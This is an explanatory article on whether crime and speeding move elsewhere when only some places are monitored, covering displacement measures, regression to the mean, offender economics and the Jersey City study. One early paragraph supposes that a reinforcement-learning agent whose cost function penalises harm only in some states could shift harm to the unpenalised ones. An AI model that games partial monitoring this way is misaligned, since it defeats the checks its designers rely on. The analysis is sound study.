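# When Only Some Places Are Monitored: Displacement of Harm in Crime Prevention, Speed Enforcement and Optimizing Agents

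## How harm can respond to partial monitoring, and how the response is measured

Enforcement rarely covers everything. Police officers patrol some streets but not others, and a speed camera measures speed at one point on a road that may be many kilometres long. Criminologists have asked since at least the 1970s how harm changes in the places that aren't monitored, and road-safety researchers ask much the same question about cameras.

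A burglar might break into two houses a month on each of two adjacent streets. If the police begin to patrol the first street every evening, and the burglar stays away from it, burglaries on the second street may rise to four a month, leaving the town's total unchanged. They may stay at two, which halves the total. Or they may fall to one, because the burglar is unsure how far the patrols reach.

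A driver has the same options. On a road with a 90 km/h limit, someone who usually does 100 slows to 88 for a camera. A kilometre later, the driver may be doing 108 to make up lost time, 100 as usual, or 94 in case there is another camera.

Displacement is a rise in harm at unmonitored places, times, targets or methods, caused by monitoring elsewhere, as with four burglaries on the second street or 108 km/h after the camera. Localized compliance means that harm falls where it is monitored and stays at its old level everywhere else, as with two burglaries or 100 km/h. Diffusion of benefits is a fall in harm outside the monitored area caused by the monitoring, as with one burglary or 94 km/h. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994) proposed this last term for an effect that evaluators had reported under various names ("halo" effect, "free rider" effect) without recognizing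 its general nature.

Displacement raises harm outside the monitored zone above its previous level, whereas localized compliance leaves it unchanged there. People often confuse the two because both leave plenty of harm just past the edge of the zone. A driver who passes a camera at 88 and then returns to his usual 100 is complying locally; speeding is displaced only if he then goes faster than before, say at 108. The literature on cameras blurs this distinction. *Overt vs. covert speed cameras in combination with delayed vs. immediate feedback* (Marciano, Setter and Norman, 2015) describes the kangaroo effect, in which drivers brake for a camera and accelerate after it, as speeding up "to compensate for the loss of time". Yet the two road studies it cites found only that mean speed 500 metres past the camera matched mean speed 500 metres before it. Under localized compliance, each extra camera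 or patrol removes some harm and adds none, whereas under full displacement there is no net reduction.

People in the same population can respond to enforcement in different ways. The European Commission's *Speed Enforcement* (2018) reports a British survey in which Campbell and Stradling asked drivers how they had reacted to a speeding fine. Between 41 and 56% said they drove more slowly afterwards both at cameras and elsewhere, 30 to 32% said they slowed down only at cameras, and 14 to 15% said they did neither. These are drivers' own accounts, and the three groups don't identify drivers who sped up after a camera to make up lost time. Even so, an average across all the drivers would hide the differences between them. If offenders weigh risk against reward, as the rational-offender model supposes, the size of each group presumably depends on what they stand to gain by offending elsewhere.

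Software agents can also be monitored only in part. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe a framework in which designers give an AI agent a reward for doing its task and a separate cost function that penalizes violations. The designers train the agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total expected cost under a limit. Cost coverage is partial if the function assigns a cost to a harm in some states and zero to the same harm in others. The agent is then in roughly the position of a driver on a road with one camera, and the evidence on people offers a first idea of which response to expect and what it depends on.

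### The forms displacement can take

Harm can shift in ways other than moving to a nearby place. Clarke and Weisburd credit the criminologist Thomas Reppetto with first describing five forms of displacement in 1976, and later writers often add a sixth.

- Offenders change place. A street prostitution market shifts to an existing market in another part of town, an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, one of a series of guides for police analysts.
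- They change the time. Offenders wait out a police crackdown and start again when it ends, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* describes as a common form, since crackdowns are temporary by definition.
- They change the target. Britain required steering-column locks on all new cars from 1970. New cars fell from 20.9% of all cars stolen in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed about the same, because thieves turned to older cars without the locks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain, at least in the short run.
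- They change the method. When British post offices installed barriers against over-the-counter robbery, some robbers came back with sledgehammers, without much success.
- They change the type of offence. A thief who can no longer drive a car away breaks into it instead, or takes up carjacking.
- Another offender steps in. The police arrest a drug dealer, the customers are still there, and somebody else starts selling to them.

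Whether the sixth form counts as displacement is disputed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* limits the term to changes that offenders make so that they can continue to offend, and classes a newcomer as a replacement. The distinction makes no difference to a resident counting crimes on the street, but it matters a lot to a researcher studying whether monitoring changes a given person's conduct, because the arrested dealer in the drug example has stopped.

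Harm may also become smaller or larger when it moves. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new harm is smaller, as when robbers turn to petty theft or when 100 crimes disappear from one area and 50 appear in another. They call it malign when the new harm is greater, as when offenders shift to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

Researchers have checked for some forms of displacement much more often than others. *The Evidence on Displacement*, published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives counts from Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers's review of 102 evaluations of measures that reduce the opportunity for crime. Of 572 checks for displacement or diffusion, 272 concerned place and only 31 concerned time. Yet evaluators found displacement in time in 11 of those 31 checks, a higher share than for any other form. That share is based on few checks, and evaluators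 may have looked at timing mostly where they already suspected a shift. Most of what researchers know about displacement concerns movement between neighbouring places.

### Treated, catchment and control areas

To find out where a harm went, a researcher counts it before and after the intervention in at least three areas. The treated area receives the patrols or the camera. The catchment area is the ring around it, where displaced harm or diffused benefits would most likely appear. The control area is a similar place that the intervention doesn't reach, and it shows what would have happened anyway.

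The catchment area has to lie within the offenders' normal range of movement and the control area outside it, because unrecognized displacement makes a programme look better than it is. *Step 48* gives an example in which crime falls from 100 to 75 in a treated area, rises from 100 to 110 in the adjacent area and stays at 100 in a distant area. An analyst who uses the adjacent area as the control will conclude that crime in the treated area would have risen to 110 without the programme, and that the programme prevented 35 crimes. Using the distant area as the control shows that the programme prevented 25 crimes in the treated area but displaced 10 to the adjacent area, for a net reduction of 15.

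The size of the ring also matters. A few displaced crimes are hard to detect in a very large ring, where many crimes happen anyway, but they may fall outside a very small one. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, Weisburd and Green (1995) drew a two-block ring around hot spots (small places, such as street segments or corners, with a high concentration of crime) in Minneapolis. They described this size as a compromise between the two risks, and accepted from the start that they would miss any crime that moved further.

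The same design works for other forms of displacement if the analyst redefines the "area". If a programme runs only at weekends, Fridays and Mondays can serve as the catchment and the middle of the week as the control. For a speed camera, the catchment is the stretches of road before and after it.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Three areas and two periods yield six numbers. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, presented a way to boil them down to one, the weighted displacement quotient, which they applied to a set of burglary-prevention schemes funded by the British Home Office. Let A be the count of crimes in the treated area, B the count in the catchment area and C the count in the control area, with 0 for the period before the intervention and 1 for the period after it. Then

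WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C removes any citywide trend. The denominator is the change in the treated area relative to the control, and it is negative if the intervention worked. The numerator is the same calculation for the catchment area.

Suppose that burglaries fall from 100 to 70 in the treated area, rise from 200 to 215 in the catchment area, and stay at 1,000 in the control area. The numerator is 0.215 − 0.200 = 0.015, and the denominator is 0.070 − 0.100 = −0.030. The quotient is −0.5, which means that half of the reduction moved to the catchment area, where burglaries rose by 15 while they fell by 30 in the treated area.

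| Quotient | Meaning, if harm fell in the treated area |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion, and larger than the direct effect |
| Between 0 and 1 | Diffusion of benefits |
| 0 | No net change in the catchment area |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement, but smaller than the gain |
| −1 | Displacement cancels the gain |
| Below −1 | Displacement exceeds the gain |

Accounting for the trend in the control area can reverse the verdict on a scheme that looked half successful. If the counts for A and B stay the same but burglaries in the control area fall from 1,000 to 900, a shared decline of 10% would have brought the treated area to 90 and the ring to 180 without the intervention. The scheme therefore removed 20 burglaries from the treated area and added 35 in the ring, which is a net increase of 15 and a quotient of −1.75.

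The formula can mislead in two other ways. First, it makes sense only if the bottom of the fraction is negative. If burglaries rise in both the treated area and the ring, the top and bottom are both positive, and a careless reader will mistake the positive quotient for diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C* therefore treats the bottom as a "success measure" in its own right, and it is sensible to check that first. Second, the quotient is a proportion, so it doesn't show scale. A value of −0.5 can mean 15 burglaries displaced for 30 prevented, or one for two. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix B* therefore pairs it with the total net effect, which is the number of crimes prevented in the treated area and the ring together, after allowing for the trend in the control area. In the original example that is 30 − 15 = 15.

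A quotient of zero is consistent with localized compliance but does not prove it, because, as Weisburd and Green point out, displacement and diffusion of equal size would cancel each other out in the catchment area. Some burglars might move next door while others gave up on the whole neighbourhood, and the count in the catchment area would not change.

### Regression to the mean

Before-and-after counts have another weakness, unrelated to how offenders respond. Authorities usually send patrols or install cameras where harm has recently been high. Because an unusually high count is partly due to chance, a place chosen for having one will tend to have a lower count next time even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

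Road data from Utah, in the National Academies Press' *Illustrating Regression to the Mean*, show how large the effect can be. They cover collisions between vehicles and wildlife on 3,699 one-mile stretches of road, which stayed largely unaltered from 1995 to 2000. The average barely changed, from 0.281 crashes a year per stretch in the first three years to 0.279 in the next three. But crashes on the 17 worst stretches fell 18%, from 416 to 340, while the 2,763 stretches with no crashes in the first period had 431 in the second. If someone had put up a warning sign at each of the 17 worst stretches in 1997, the 18% drop would have looked like the signs' effect in a simple comparison of the two periods.

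The Utah figure is uncomfortably close to the effect researchers attribute to speed cameras, which the European Commission's best estimates put at 15 to 20% fewer accidents. It does not carry over directly, since wildlife collisions are rarer and more erratic than crashes in general, but critics of cameras were right to raise the problem of regression to the mean. Brenac reanalysed a study by Jones and colleagues in 2010 and found that regression accounted for more of the apparent benefit than Jones and colleagues had calculated.

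Regression to the mean distorts the comparison most when the same years are used both to select the site and as the "before" period, as Transport Scotland warns in its report on safety-camera statistics. One remedy is to take the "before" figures from earlier years, which excludes the spike that prompted the camera. Another is to compare camera sites with similar sites that never got a camera. Li and colleagues did this in 2013 with 771 camera sites and 4,787 reference sites, and found 23% and 26% fewer injury accidents using two statistical methods. Gorell and Sexton corrected for regression at 77 London cameras and found a 12% reduction in all injury collisions. The benefit near the camera therefore remains after correction, though its size varies considerably between studies.

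Randomized experiments account for regression to the mean by design, because the treated and untreated places come from the same list of high-harm places and should move back toward the average equally. The Minneapolis experiment randomly assigned 110 hot spots to extra patrol or ordinary policing. Weisburd and Green found a statistically significant fall in crime calls at 13 of the hot spots with extra patrol and at seven of those without it.

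Random assignment protects the estimate for the treated area from bias but does not match the ring around it, and most studies of displacement don't use random assignment. Without it, regression to the mean also distorts the quotient. Suppose that burglaries in the example's treated area would have fallen by 10 of the 30 even without patrols, because the police had picked the area after a bad year. The patrols then prevented 20 burglaries, and the 15 extra burglaries in the ring offset three-quarters of the true gain rather than the half given by the formula.

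## The case that penalized harm moves elsewhere

People who expect displacement argue that locks, lights and patrols remove one opportunity for crime but leave the motive in place. A burglar who finds a new lock on a door still needs money, so he looks for another opportunity. Gabor (1977), in *The Phenomenon of Displacement in Police Prevention Programs*, spelled out the underlying assumption that if nobody can eliminate crime or reduce it substantially, efforts to prevent it will only make it reappear "in another form, time or place".

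Gabor was writing about what criminologists then called mechanical prevention, which reduces opportunities for crime. Corrective prevention addresses presumed causes such as unemployment or addiction. He pointed out that mechanical prevention in one neighbourhood works only if offenders stick to one kind of crime and stay in areas they know, and he doubted that most of them do. Julian Roebuck had studied 400 offenders in Washington, D.C., and found that more than half habitually committed at least two kinds of crime.

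Thomas Reppetto's 1976 article *Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon*, the source of the five forms of displacement, is part of the same debate. Barnes cites it for the argument that displacement is harmful and inevitable, so social programmes would be more effective than reducing opportunities for crime, though more expensive and difficult. Reppetto's own fieldwork supports a more qualified position.

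### What burglars in Boston said they would do

The fieldwork was a study of residential crime in metropolitan Boston, released in draft as Urban Systems Research & Engineering's *Crime and Housing in a Metropolitan Area* (1973). The researchers examined police records, surveyed nearly 1,000 residents and interviewed about 100 convicted burglars. They asked the burglars what they would do if their present targets became harder to break into. Eighty responded, and each could give more than one answer.

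| Answer | All (80) | Drug users (42) | Others (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop breaking and entering | 15% | 7% | 24% |
| Shift to other homes | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| Shift to non-residential buildings | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Shift to other illegal activities | 28% | 41% | 13% |
| Learn new burglary skills | 23% | 29% | 15% |
| Get a job, instead of burglary or alongside it | 8% | 2% | 13% |

Few of them expected to give up burglary. Drug users, who averaged five burglaries a week, were the least likely to say they would stop and the most likely to say they would turn to other crimes. Only a fifth of all the burglars mentioned burgling other homes. An evaluator who counted burglaries on the surrounding streets would therefore miss much of what these men said they would do, including the most common answer, switching to other crimes.

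These are answers to a hypothetical question from people the police had already caught. Urban Systems Research & Engineering acknowledged that nobody knew how well they represented burglars in general, and that there was too little information to forecast displacement in detail.

The researchers expected burglars to relocate if the authorities secured only one kind of neighbourhood, but thought their options were limited. Burglars under 18 tended to work close to home, and 65% of them usually went on foot, compared with 4% of those over 25. Young black burglars from the inner city could shift to adjacent areas but probably wouldn't go to the outlying suburbs, because many had no car, felt conspicuous there or knew too little about the targets. White burglars could move between the suburbs and the city's transient apartment districts, but the researchers thought they would stand out too much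 in black neighbourhoods.

Arrest records are consistent with the study's conclusion that race limited where burglars worked. In one group of predominantly white suburbs, 93% of the people arrested for burglary were white. But in interviews, 59% of the white burglars and 72% of the others said they would still work in a neighbourhood where the residents were of a different race. Race may therefore have been a weaker barrier than the study concluded.

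The researchers also worried that stronger doors in large housing projects might lead burglars to commit more robberies. The offenders there were all under 25 and mostly lived in the project, and the researchers thought job training and similar opportunities could reduce crime with little displacement. They saw some benefit in a shift from robbery to burglary, since most people would rather lose property while they are out than face a robber.

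### Early reports of displacement

Some early evaluations seemed to show displacement. Gabor describes a study by S. J. Press of New York's 20th police precinct, where the city increased police manpower by 40% in 1966. After adjustment for trends elsewhere, felonies fell by about 24 a week in that precinct and rose by about seven a week in the neighbouring 22nd. If the extra police caused both changes, the increase in the 22nd offset roughly 30% of the reduction in the 20th. But police manpower in the 22nd fell by 11% over the same period, which could have raised crime there without any displacement.

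Bus robberies in New York were almost unknown in early 1968 but had reached 67 a month by August 1969, when the city began to require exact fares. They then fell by 98%. On the subway, which was about as close a substitute as a bus robber could find, robberies had been growing by 46% a year before the change and grew by 92% a year afterwards.

Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson, who reported these figures, also suggested another explanation. Robbing buses may have become popular after a few people showed how easy it was, and some of the robbers may have moved there from the subway. Once robbing buses was no longer profitable, some of the robberies returned to the subway, but the rise there was only a fraction of the fall on the buses. That would still be displacement, but much less than the doubling of the subway's growth rate suggests.

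Gabor complained that most writers who reported displacement in this period never said what result would have counted as evidence against it. In a later article, *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis*, Gabor again found the few existing studies full of methodological problems. The early record therefore shows that displacement can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it does.

### When moving pays

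Economists reach a similar view. In Gary Becker's 1968 model, a person weighs the gain from a crime against the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. If a punishment has a severity of 60 and a one-in-ten chance of being imposed, the expected penalty is 6. The model covers whether to offend, not where, so applying it to monitored and unmonitored places also requires including the burden of moving between them.

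Take an offender who works on street 1. Let g1 and g2 be the gains from a crime on street 1 and street 2, e1 and e2 the expected penalties there, and m the cost of moving from the first street to the second. Stopping is worth zero. The offender has three options:

- Staying is worth g1 − e1.
- Moving is worth g2 − e2 − m.
- Stopping is worth 0.

He moves if g2 − e2 − m is greater than both g1 − e1 and zero. He stops if staying and moving are both worth less than zero. Otherwise he carries on where he is.

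Suppose an offender gains 10 from a crime on street 1 and 8 from one on street 2, moving to the other street costs 1, and neither street has any enforcement at first. The police then patrol street 1, which creates an expected penalty of 6 there. Suppose instead that a crime on street 2 yields only 4, moving costs 5, and the new penalty on street 1 is 12.

| Option | Rich second street, cheap move | Poor second street, costly move |
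|---|---|---|
| Stay on street 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Move to street 2 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Choice | Move | Stop |

In the first case, the penalty of 6 makes the offender move to street 2, because any penalty above 3 makes street 2 the better choice. If he had nowhere else to go, the same penalty would not deter him, since staying on street 1 would still be worth 4. Crime on street 1 falls to zero, so an evaluator who looked only at street 1 would conclude that the patrol had deterred him.

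Raising the penalty on street 1, even to 100, would make no difference, because moving to street 2 would still be worth 7 to the offender. The police could stop him only by creating an expected penalty of more than 7 on street 2 as well, or by making it harder to move. He would also stop if he could earn the equivalent of 7.5 from legal work in the same time. This gives an economic reason for the social programmes that critics of mechanical prevention favoured.

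In the second case, crime on street 2 is unprofitable even before the patrol begins, because moving there costs more than the crime would yield. Once the penalty on street 1 exceeds 10, he has no profitable crime left.

A city contains offenders of both kinds, so the model predicts that only some crime will move, and that more will move where moving is easy and the next target is nearly as good as the last. Car thieves in Britain faced these conditions when steering-column locks appeared on new cars, because older cars without the locks were parked on the same streets.

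For harm to move elsewhere, the motive also has to last. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) contrast theft with a drunken brawl outside a bar. A thief whom police keep off one street still wants money the next day. If a patrol keeps two drunks apart, they may never fight, because neither man set out to fight and neither will go to another bar to find one. They tested this distinction with an experiment in Bogotá, where property crime seemed to move to nearby streets and violent crime did not.

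They also use the economic argument to ask what must be true if a programme in a few places lowers profitable crime across a whole city. At least one of three conditions must hold: the profits of crime are concentrated in a few places, so street 2 is a poor substitute; some offenders are unwilling to move; or the total supply of crime responds strongly to the risk of arrest in a small number of areas. Someone who doubts displacement therefore needs to show that at least one of these conditions holds for the crime in question.

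### Drug trafficking

Drug traffickers come closest to the offender in the first example because they work for profit, have many possible routes, and still have customers after a seizure. The economist Melissa Dell studied them in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015). Mexico's National Action Party (PAN) was leading a national campaign against trafficking, and PAN mayors generally cracked down harder locally. Dell compared municipalities where the PAN's candidate for mayor had narrowly won with those where the candidate had narrowly lost. Close elections are partly a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

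Dell modelled the Mexican road network to find out where the drugs went, assuming that traffickers took the cheapest route to the United States. In the model, a PAN victory raised the cost of passing through a municipality, and Dell used this to predict which detours traffickers would take. The evidence supported the predictions. Close PAN victories diverted drug traffic, and violence increased along the alternative routes.

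This is stronger evidence than a simple rise in crime next door, because the model specified in advance which places should be affected, including some far away that a ring around each municipality would have missed. Drug-related violence also rose substantially where the crackdowns took place, apparently because rival traffickers fought for territory that the weakened local group could no longer hold. A weighted displacement quotient for violence would be misleading here, because violence grew in both places even though the traffic moved.

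*Network-based modeling of cocaine trafficking flows and displacement effects* (Peters, Oetker and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to cocaine shipments across the world. It uses a computer simulation, so its results are predictions about traffickers, not observations of them. Modeling the flows makes sense because claims that enforcement pushes cocaine from one port to another usually rest on seizures, and seizures depend partly on where customs officers look.

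Peters and colleagues' network links 224 countries and territories by land borders and container-shipping routes. They estimated each link's risk of interception from features such as the volume of container traffic, control of corruption in the destination country and closeness to cocaine-producing countries. The simulated traffickers choose the routes with the lowest total risk. The researchers tuned the model against known seizures and kept the 100 versions that fitted best. In each version, they identified the five links that carried the most undetected cocaine.

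For 2023, the model predicted large undetected flows from Panama to Europe. The researchers then simulated seven European countries carrying out extra inspections of ships from Panama. The links from Panama to those countries dropped out of the top five in every version, although smaller amounts could still pass along them. New undetected flows appeared from Brazil to Belgium and from Ecuador to France, and the existing route from Venezuela to Spain became more important.

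In a second scenario, the seven countries inspected more ships from all of South America, Central America and the Caribbean. Undetected cocaine then tended to arrive on the routes from Morocco to Spain, from Russia to Poland and from Panama to the United Kingdom. Neither Poland nor the United Kingdom was among the seven countries.

The model holds the amount of cocaine that each country produces and consumes fixed, so whatever no longer arrives by one route has to arrive by another. Its results are therefore not evidence that inspections never reduce trafficking. The model also leaves out the cost of bribing port workers and the risk of prison, which Peters and colleagues list among its limitations. Moving would probably be more expensive than in the simulation for a trafficker who needs new contacts in the new port. The simulation can still usefully suggest where traffickers would go if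 they did move.

### Offenders who know few places

The main objection to this view is that most offenders, unlike traffickers, don't compare every street in a city, and many know only a few. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* argues that displacement is limited because offenders have difficulty adapting quickly. It cites a Dutch review of 55 studies from around the world, of which 22 found no displacement and the other 33 found some, but never as much as the crime prevented. The European Crime Prevention Network's briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) also concludes that displacement is not common, although it concedes that shifts are hard to detect and may fall outside the district of the police force concerned.

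The Boston interviews partly support the objection. A quarter of the burglars did no planning before a burglary, and only 14% did a lot. Someone who has never considered street 2 won't move there, however profitable it might be. The economic model counts the effort of learning about a new area against moving, and for a casual offender that effort may be enough to make him stop.

But a repeat offender needs to learn an area only once. In the second example, the casual offender would have lost 5 by moving and gained 4 from a single crime on street 2, so he stopped. If the whole loss of 5 is the effort of getting to know the street, two crimes there leave a net gain of 3 and ten leave a net gain of 35, so a repeat offender would move.

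The Boston burglars differed in this respect. Of those over 25, 32% planned a lot, compared with 6% of those aged 18 to 25, and the older men were also more mobile than the juveniles. A drug user who broke into five homes a week could, within days, make up for the effort of learning a new neighbourhood. A trafficking group can spread the cost of corrupting a port worker over many containers. The objection is therefore strongest for people who offend occasionally and on impulse, and weakest for organized groups and people who live by crime.

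## The case that most harm stops and the benefits spread

Criminologists who expect little displacement start from what a crime requires. According to routine activity theory, which Cohen and Felson published in 1979, a crime happens when a likely offender finds a suitable target and no capable guardian, such as an owner or a police officer, is there to prevent it. The amount of crime therefore depends on targets and guardians as much as on the number of willing offenders. If a town puts attendants in its car parks, thieves find fewer unguarded cars, and the theory gives no reason to expect the prevented thefts to happen elsewhere.

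Clarke and Weisburd trace the older expectation of displacement to a "dispositional" bias in criminology. Most theorists had assumed that motives determine how much crime there is and that circumstances affect only its pattern. Anyone who starts from that assumption will conclude that blocked crimes reappear, regardless of the crime figures.

Rational choice theory, as Cornish and Clarke developed it in the 1980s, falls between these positions. It holds that offenders try to benefit from crime but decide with limited time, ability and information. Switching depends on whether another crime would bring roughly the same benefit without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort. Economists who expect displacement make much the same comparison. The two sides disagree about how good the alternatives usually are and how many an offender knows about.

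A good location for crime may be hard to replace. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, give the example of a street corner that suits drug dealers. It is poorly lit, an abandoned building offers places to hide drugs, and a nearby main road brings customers. A dealer who leaves may find only some of these advantages at the next corner. Braga and colleagues also cite studies in which half of all crime occurs in small hot spots. If any street would do, crime presumably wouldn't cluster so tightly. But clustering is weaker evidence for drug markets, because dealers and buyers gather partly to find one another and could, in principle, do that on a new corner.

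Two cases in which opportunities disappeared by accident support the theory. After Germany made motorcycle helmets compulsory, motorcycle thefts fell, presumably because a thief without a helmet was easy to spot. Thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that cars and bicycles don't offer the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars are generally harder to steal and that bicycles are less useful as transport. In England and Wales, suicides by domestic gas ended once the gas supply was no longer toxic, without a substantial shift to other methods.

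British car thieves who faced the new steering-column locks, by contrast, could easily steal older cars instead. Rational choice theory fits all three cases, but that makes it hard to refute unless researchers judge how good the alternatives are before they see where the crime went.

### Why benefits might spread

Opportunity theories explain why a blocked crime may not happen at all, but not why crime should also fall where nobody has blocked anything. Clarke and Weisburd proposed two mechanisms for that wider fall, which they called deterrence and discouragement.

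Deterrence spreads when offenders overestimate how far enforcement reaches. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three others, and vandalism fell sharply across the fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses around local schools, and the cameras had led to well-publicized arrests. Children therefore knew that a camera could get them caught, but they didn't know which buses had one.

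Security staff at an electronics warehouse in New Jersey began counting the camcorders and video recorders every day. Thefts of these items fell sharply, and so did thefts of radar detectors and portable CD players, which nobody was counting. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that theft and vandalism in the car parks at an English university fell from 138 incidents to 65 in the year after a camera was installed, and fell just as much in the one car park the camera did not cover.

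Uncertainty can stop an offender who would otherwise move. Suppose that the police patrol one street so heavily that crime there is no longer worthwhile. The offender could gain 8 on the next street, but moving there would reduce that gain by 1. If he knows that the police ignore the second street, moving is worth 7 and he moves. But suppose he thinks there is a two-in-three chance of facing the same patrols there, and the expected penalty under those patrols is 12. His expected penalty is then 8, which makes moving worth −1, so he stops. Any chance above seven in twelve would be enough to stop him.

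Offenders can be discouraged when a crime takes more effort or brings less reward, even if the risk of arrest stays the same. On one British public housing estate, burglars were breaking into homes for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell throughout the estate.

Suppose a meter is worth 10 to a burglar, four homes in five have one, and he counts the effort and risk of each break-in as a loss of 5. If he picks a home at random, he can expect to gain 8 − 5 = 3. Once half the meters are gone, only two homes in five have one, and he can expect to lose 1. That makes the remaining meters safer too, as long as he can't tell from outside which homes still have them.

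Clarke and Weisburd describe discouragement as an exaggerated belief that a crime is no longer worth the effort. Some of their examples fit that description. After London post offices put up screens against over-the-counter robbery, robbers also attacked staff and customers outside the screens less often, apparently because they had heard that security had improved. But the burglar in the calculation is right that most homes no longer have a meter. This difference affects how long the benefits last. Deterrence beyond the monitored area depends on a false belief, which offenders may correct, as Clarke and Weisburd say happened in some drunk-driving crackdowns. The burglar's discouragement doesn't depend on a mistake, so it can't wear off in this way.

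Deterrence can also outlast the enforcement. Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 police crackdowns in 1990, and Clarke and Weisburd summarize the results. Six studies examined whether offending stayed lower after the crackdown ended, and in five of them it did. Ten studies looked for displacement and four found it, all four in drug markets.

Researchers came across the diffusion in these examples by chance, which weakens them as evidence. When thefts and robberies fell at London Underground stations with new cameras, they also fell at nearby stations without them. The original evaluators put this down to coincidence. Clarke and Weisburd thought it could just as easily have been diffusion, but without a comparison with more distant stations, it is hard to tell who was right.

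### The Jersey City study

Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues designed a project in Jersey City, New Jersey, specifically to look for displacement and diffusion, and they summarize it in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010). They knew of no earlier study that had made displacement its main outcome. Their data are archived as *Indirect Impacts of Community Policing, Jersey City, NJ, 1997-1999*.

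The researchers chose places where displacement should be visible if it happened. The surrounding streets needed enough crime for a fall to show, but not so much that a rise would go unnoticed, and no physical boundary could keep offenders in. The researchers also favoured crimes that people commit for money, because they assumed these offenders would feel pressure to carry on.

They picked three sites but dropped one, a burglary hot spot, because the police did not carry out the plan there consistently. That left a prostitution site around Cornelison Avenue and a site for drugs and violent crime around Storms Avenue. Drug markets were a particularly good test because every case of displacement in Sherman's review involved them.

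The police did much more than add patrols. At Cornelison Avenue, two officers worked full time in the target area, and female officers posed as prostitutes in seven operations to arrest clients. The police and the city's public works staff cleaned up trouble spots, and community groups offered drug treatment and other help. At Storms Avenue, a nine-officer narcotics team took over an area that previously had two officers. Prosecutors put 21 offenders through a fast-track programme that also tried to keep them in jail before trial.

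The researchers drew two catchment areas around each site, one right next to the target and one further out. Officers had maps of the boundaries and had to justify any arrest they made outside the target area. This was meant to rule out extra policing as the cause of a fall in crime in the catchment areas.

Twelve trained observers made 6,129 observations of street activity, each covering one block for 20 minutes, before, during and after the operation. Prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70% in the first month, from about three incidents per observation to one. After adjustment for citywide trends, it also fell by 63% in the inner catchment area and 55% in the outer one. Across all the periods compared, the adjusted falls in the catchment areas ranged from 38 to 64%, and most were statistically significant.

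At Storms Avenue, visible drug activity in the target area fell by 55% in the first month. The adjusted falls in the catchment areas ranged from 33 to 80%, but none was significant at the usual 5% level, because there had been relatively little drug activity to begin with. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2004) had described the declines in both catchment areas as statistically significant in their final report to the US Justice Department, *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, so the later summary is more cautious. The evidence is firmer for disorder, such as loud disputes and public drinking, which fell by 43 to 64% in the catchment areas, with every comparison significant.

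The study had no comparison site elsewhere in the city, so the researchers used citywide emergency calls to adjust for the general trend. This helps only if calls track what observers see on the street, and the researchers found that calls from the two sites were a poor measure of street crime. Still, a citywide decline would have had to be very steep to produce falls this large, and the observations show no lasting rise in the adjacent areas.

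The evidence from street litter was more mixed. At the prostitution site, discarded condoms and broken glass became less common in the inner catchment area between the start and the middle of the operation, but more common in the outer one, as did needles and other drug equipment. Observers also saw a spike in prostitution in the outer area in January. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that some women had moved temporarily to scattered spots that never became busy.

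### What the offenders said

The researchers also interviewed people arrested at the two sites. Only three of 31 prostitutes and six of 51 drug arrestees said they had moved elsewhere. Most lived near where they worked and felt comfortable there. Some of the women described another prostitution area as "too fast" for them. Drug dealers who moved would have to compete with people already selling in a new area. "That's how people get themselves killed," one dealer said. Dealers and prostitutes also had regular customers who might not follow them.

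These answers fit the economic idea that obstacles discourage offenders from moving, and suggest that researchers can easily underestimate those obstacles. For a dealer, lacking bus fare is a small obstacle compared with expecting competitors in the new area to shoot him.

But the interviews probably understate how many people moved, because someone who had left the target area was less likely to be arrested there and then interviewed. An independent ethnographer who spoke to women in and around Cornelison Avenue found more examples of movement, including to places just outside both catchment areas. Weisburd and colleagues acknowledge this bias and consider the ethnographer's approach the better measure of displacement.

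Six of the 31 prostitutes and 13 of the 51 drug arrestees had stayed but adopted new methods, roughly twice as many as had moved. Instead of waiting on the street, some of the women had clients phone to arrange a meeting. Others worked late at night, when they thought the police had gone home. One man arrested at the drug site said he stayed out of sight on Mondays and Thursdays, when the narcotics officers came, and went back out after they left.

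There was plenty of displacement in Jersey City if the term includes changes of time and method, and the observers on the street were badly placed to see it. Weisburd and colleagues write that some offenders gave up crime but most looked for ways to carry on in the same area. They see the changes as partly beneficial because arranging appointments takes more effort and moves the trade off the street. The neighbours probably did benefit, but this is weaker evidence that the offenders had stopped.

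The interviews also suggest why crime fell in the catchment areas. Offenders did not know how long the operation would last or how far it extended, so they may have assumed the neighbouring blocks were next. Clarke and Weisburd had described this kind of deterrence. The researchers admit, however, it is odd that offenders did not later notice the police were staying out of those blocks.

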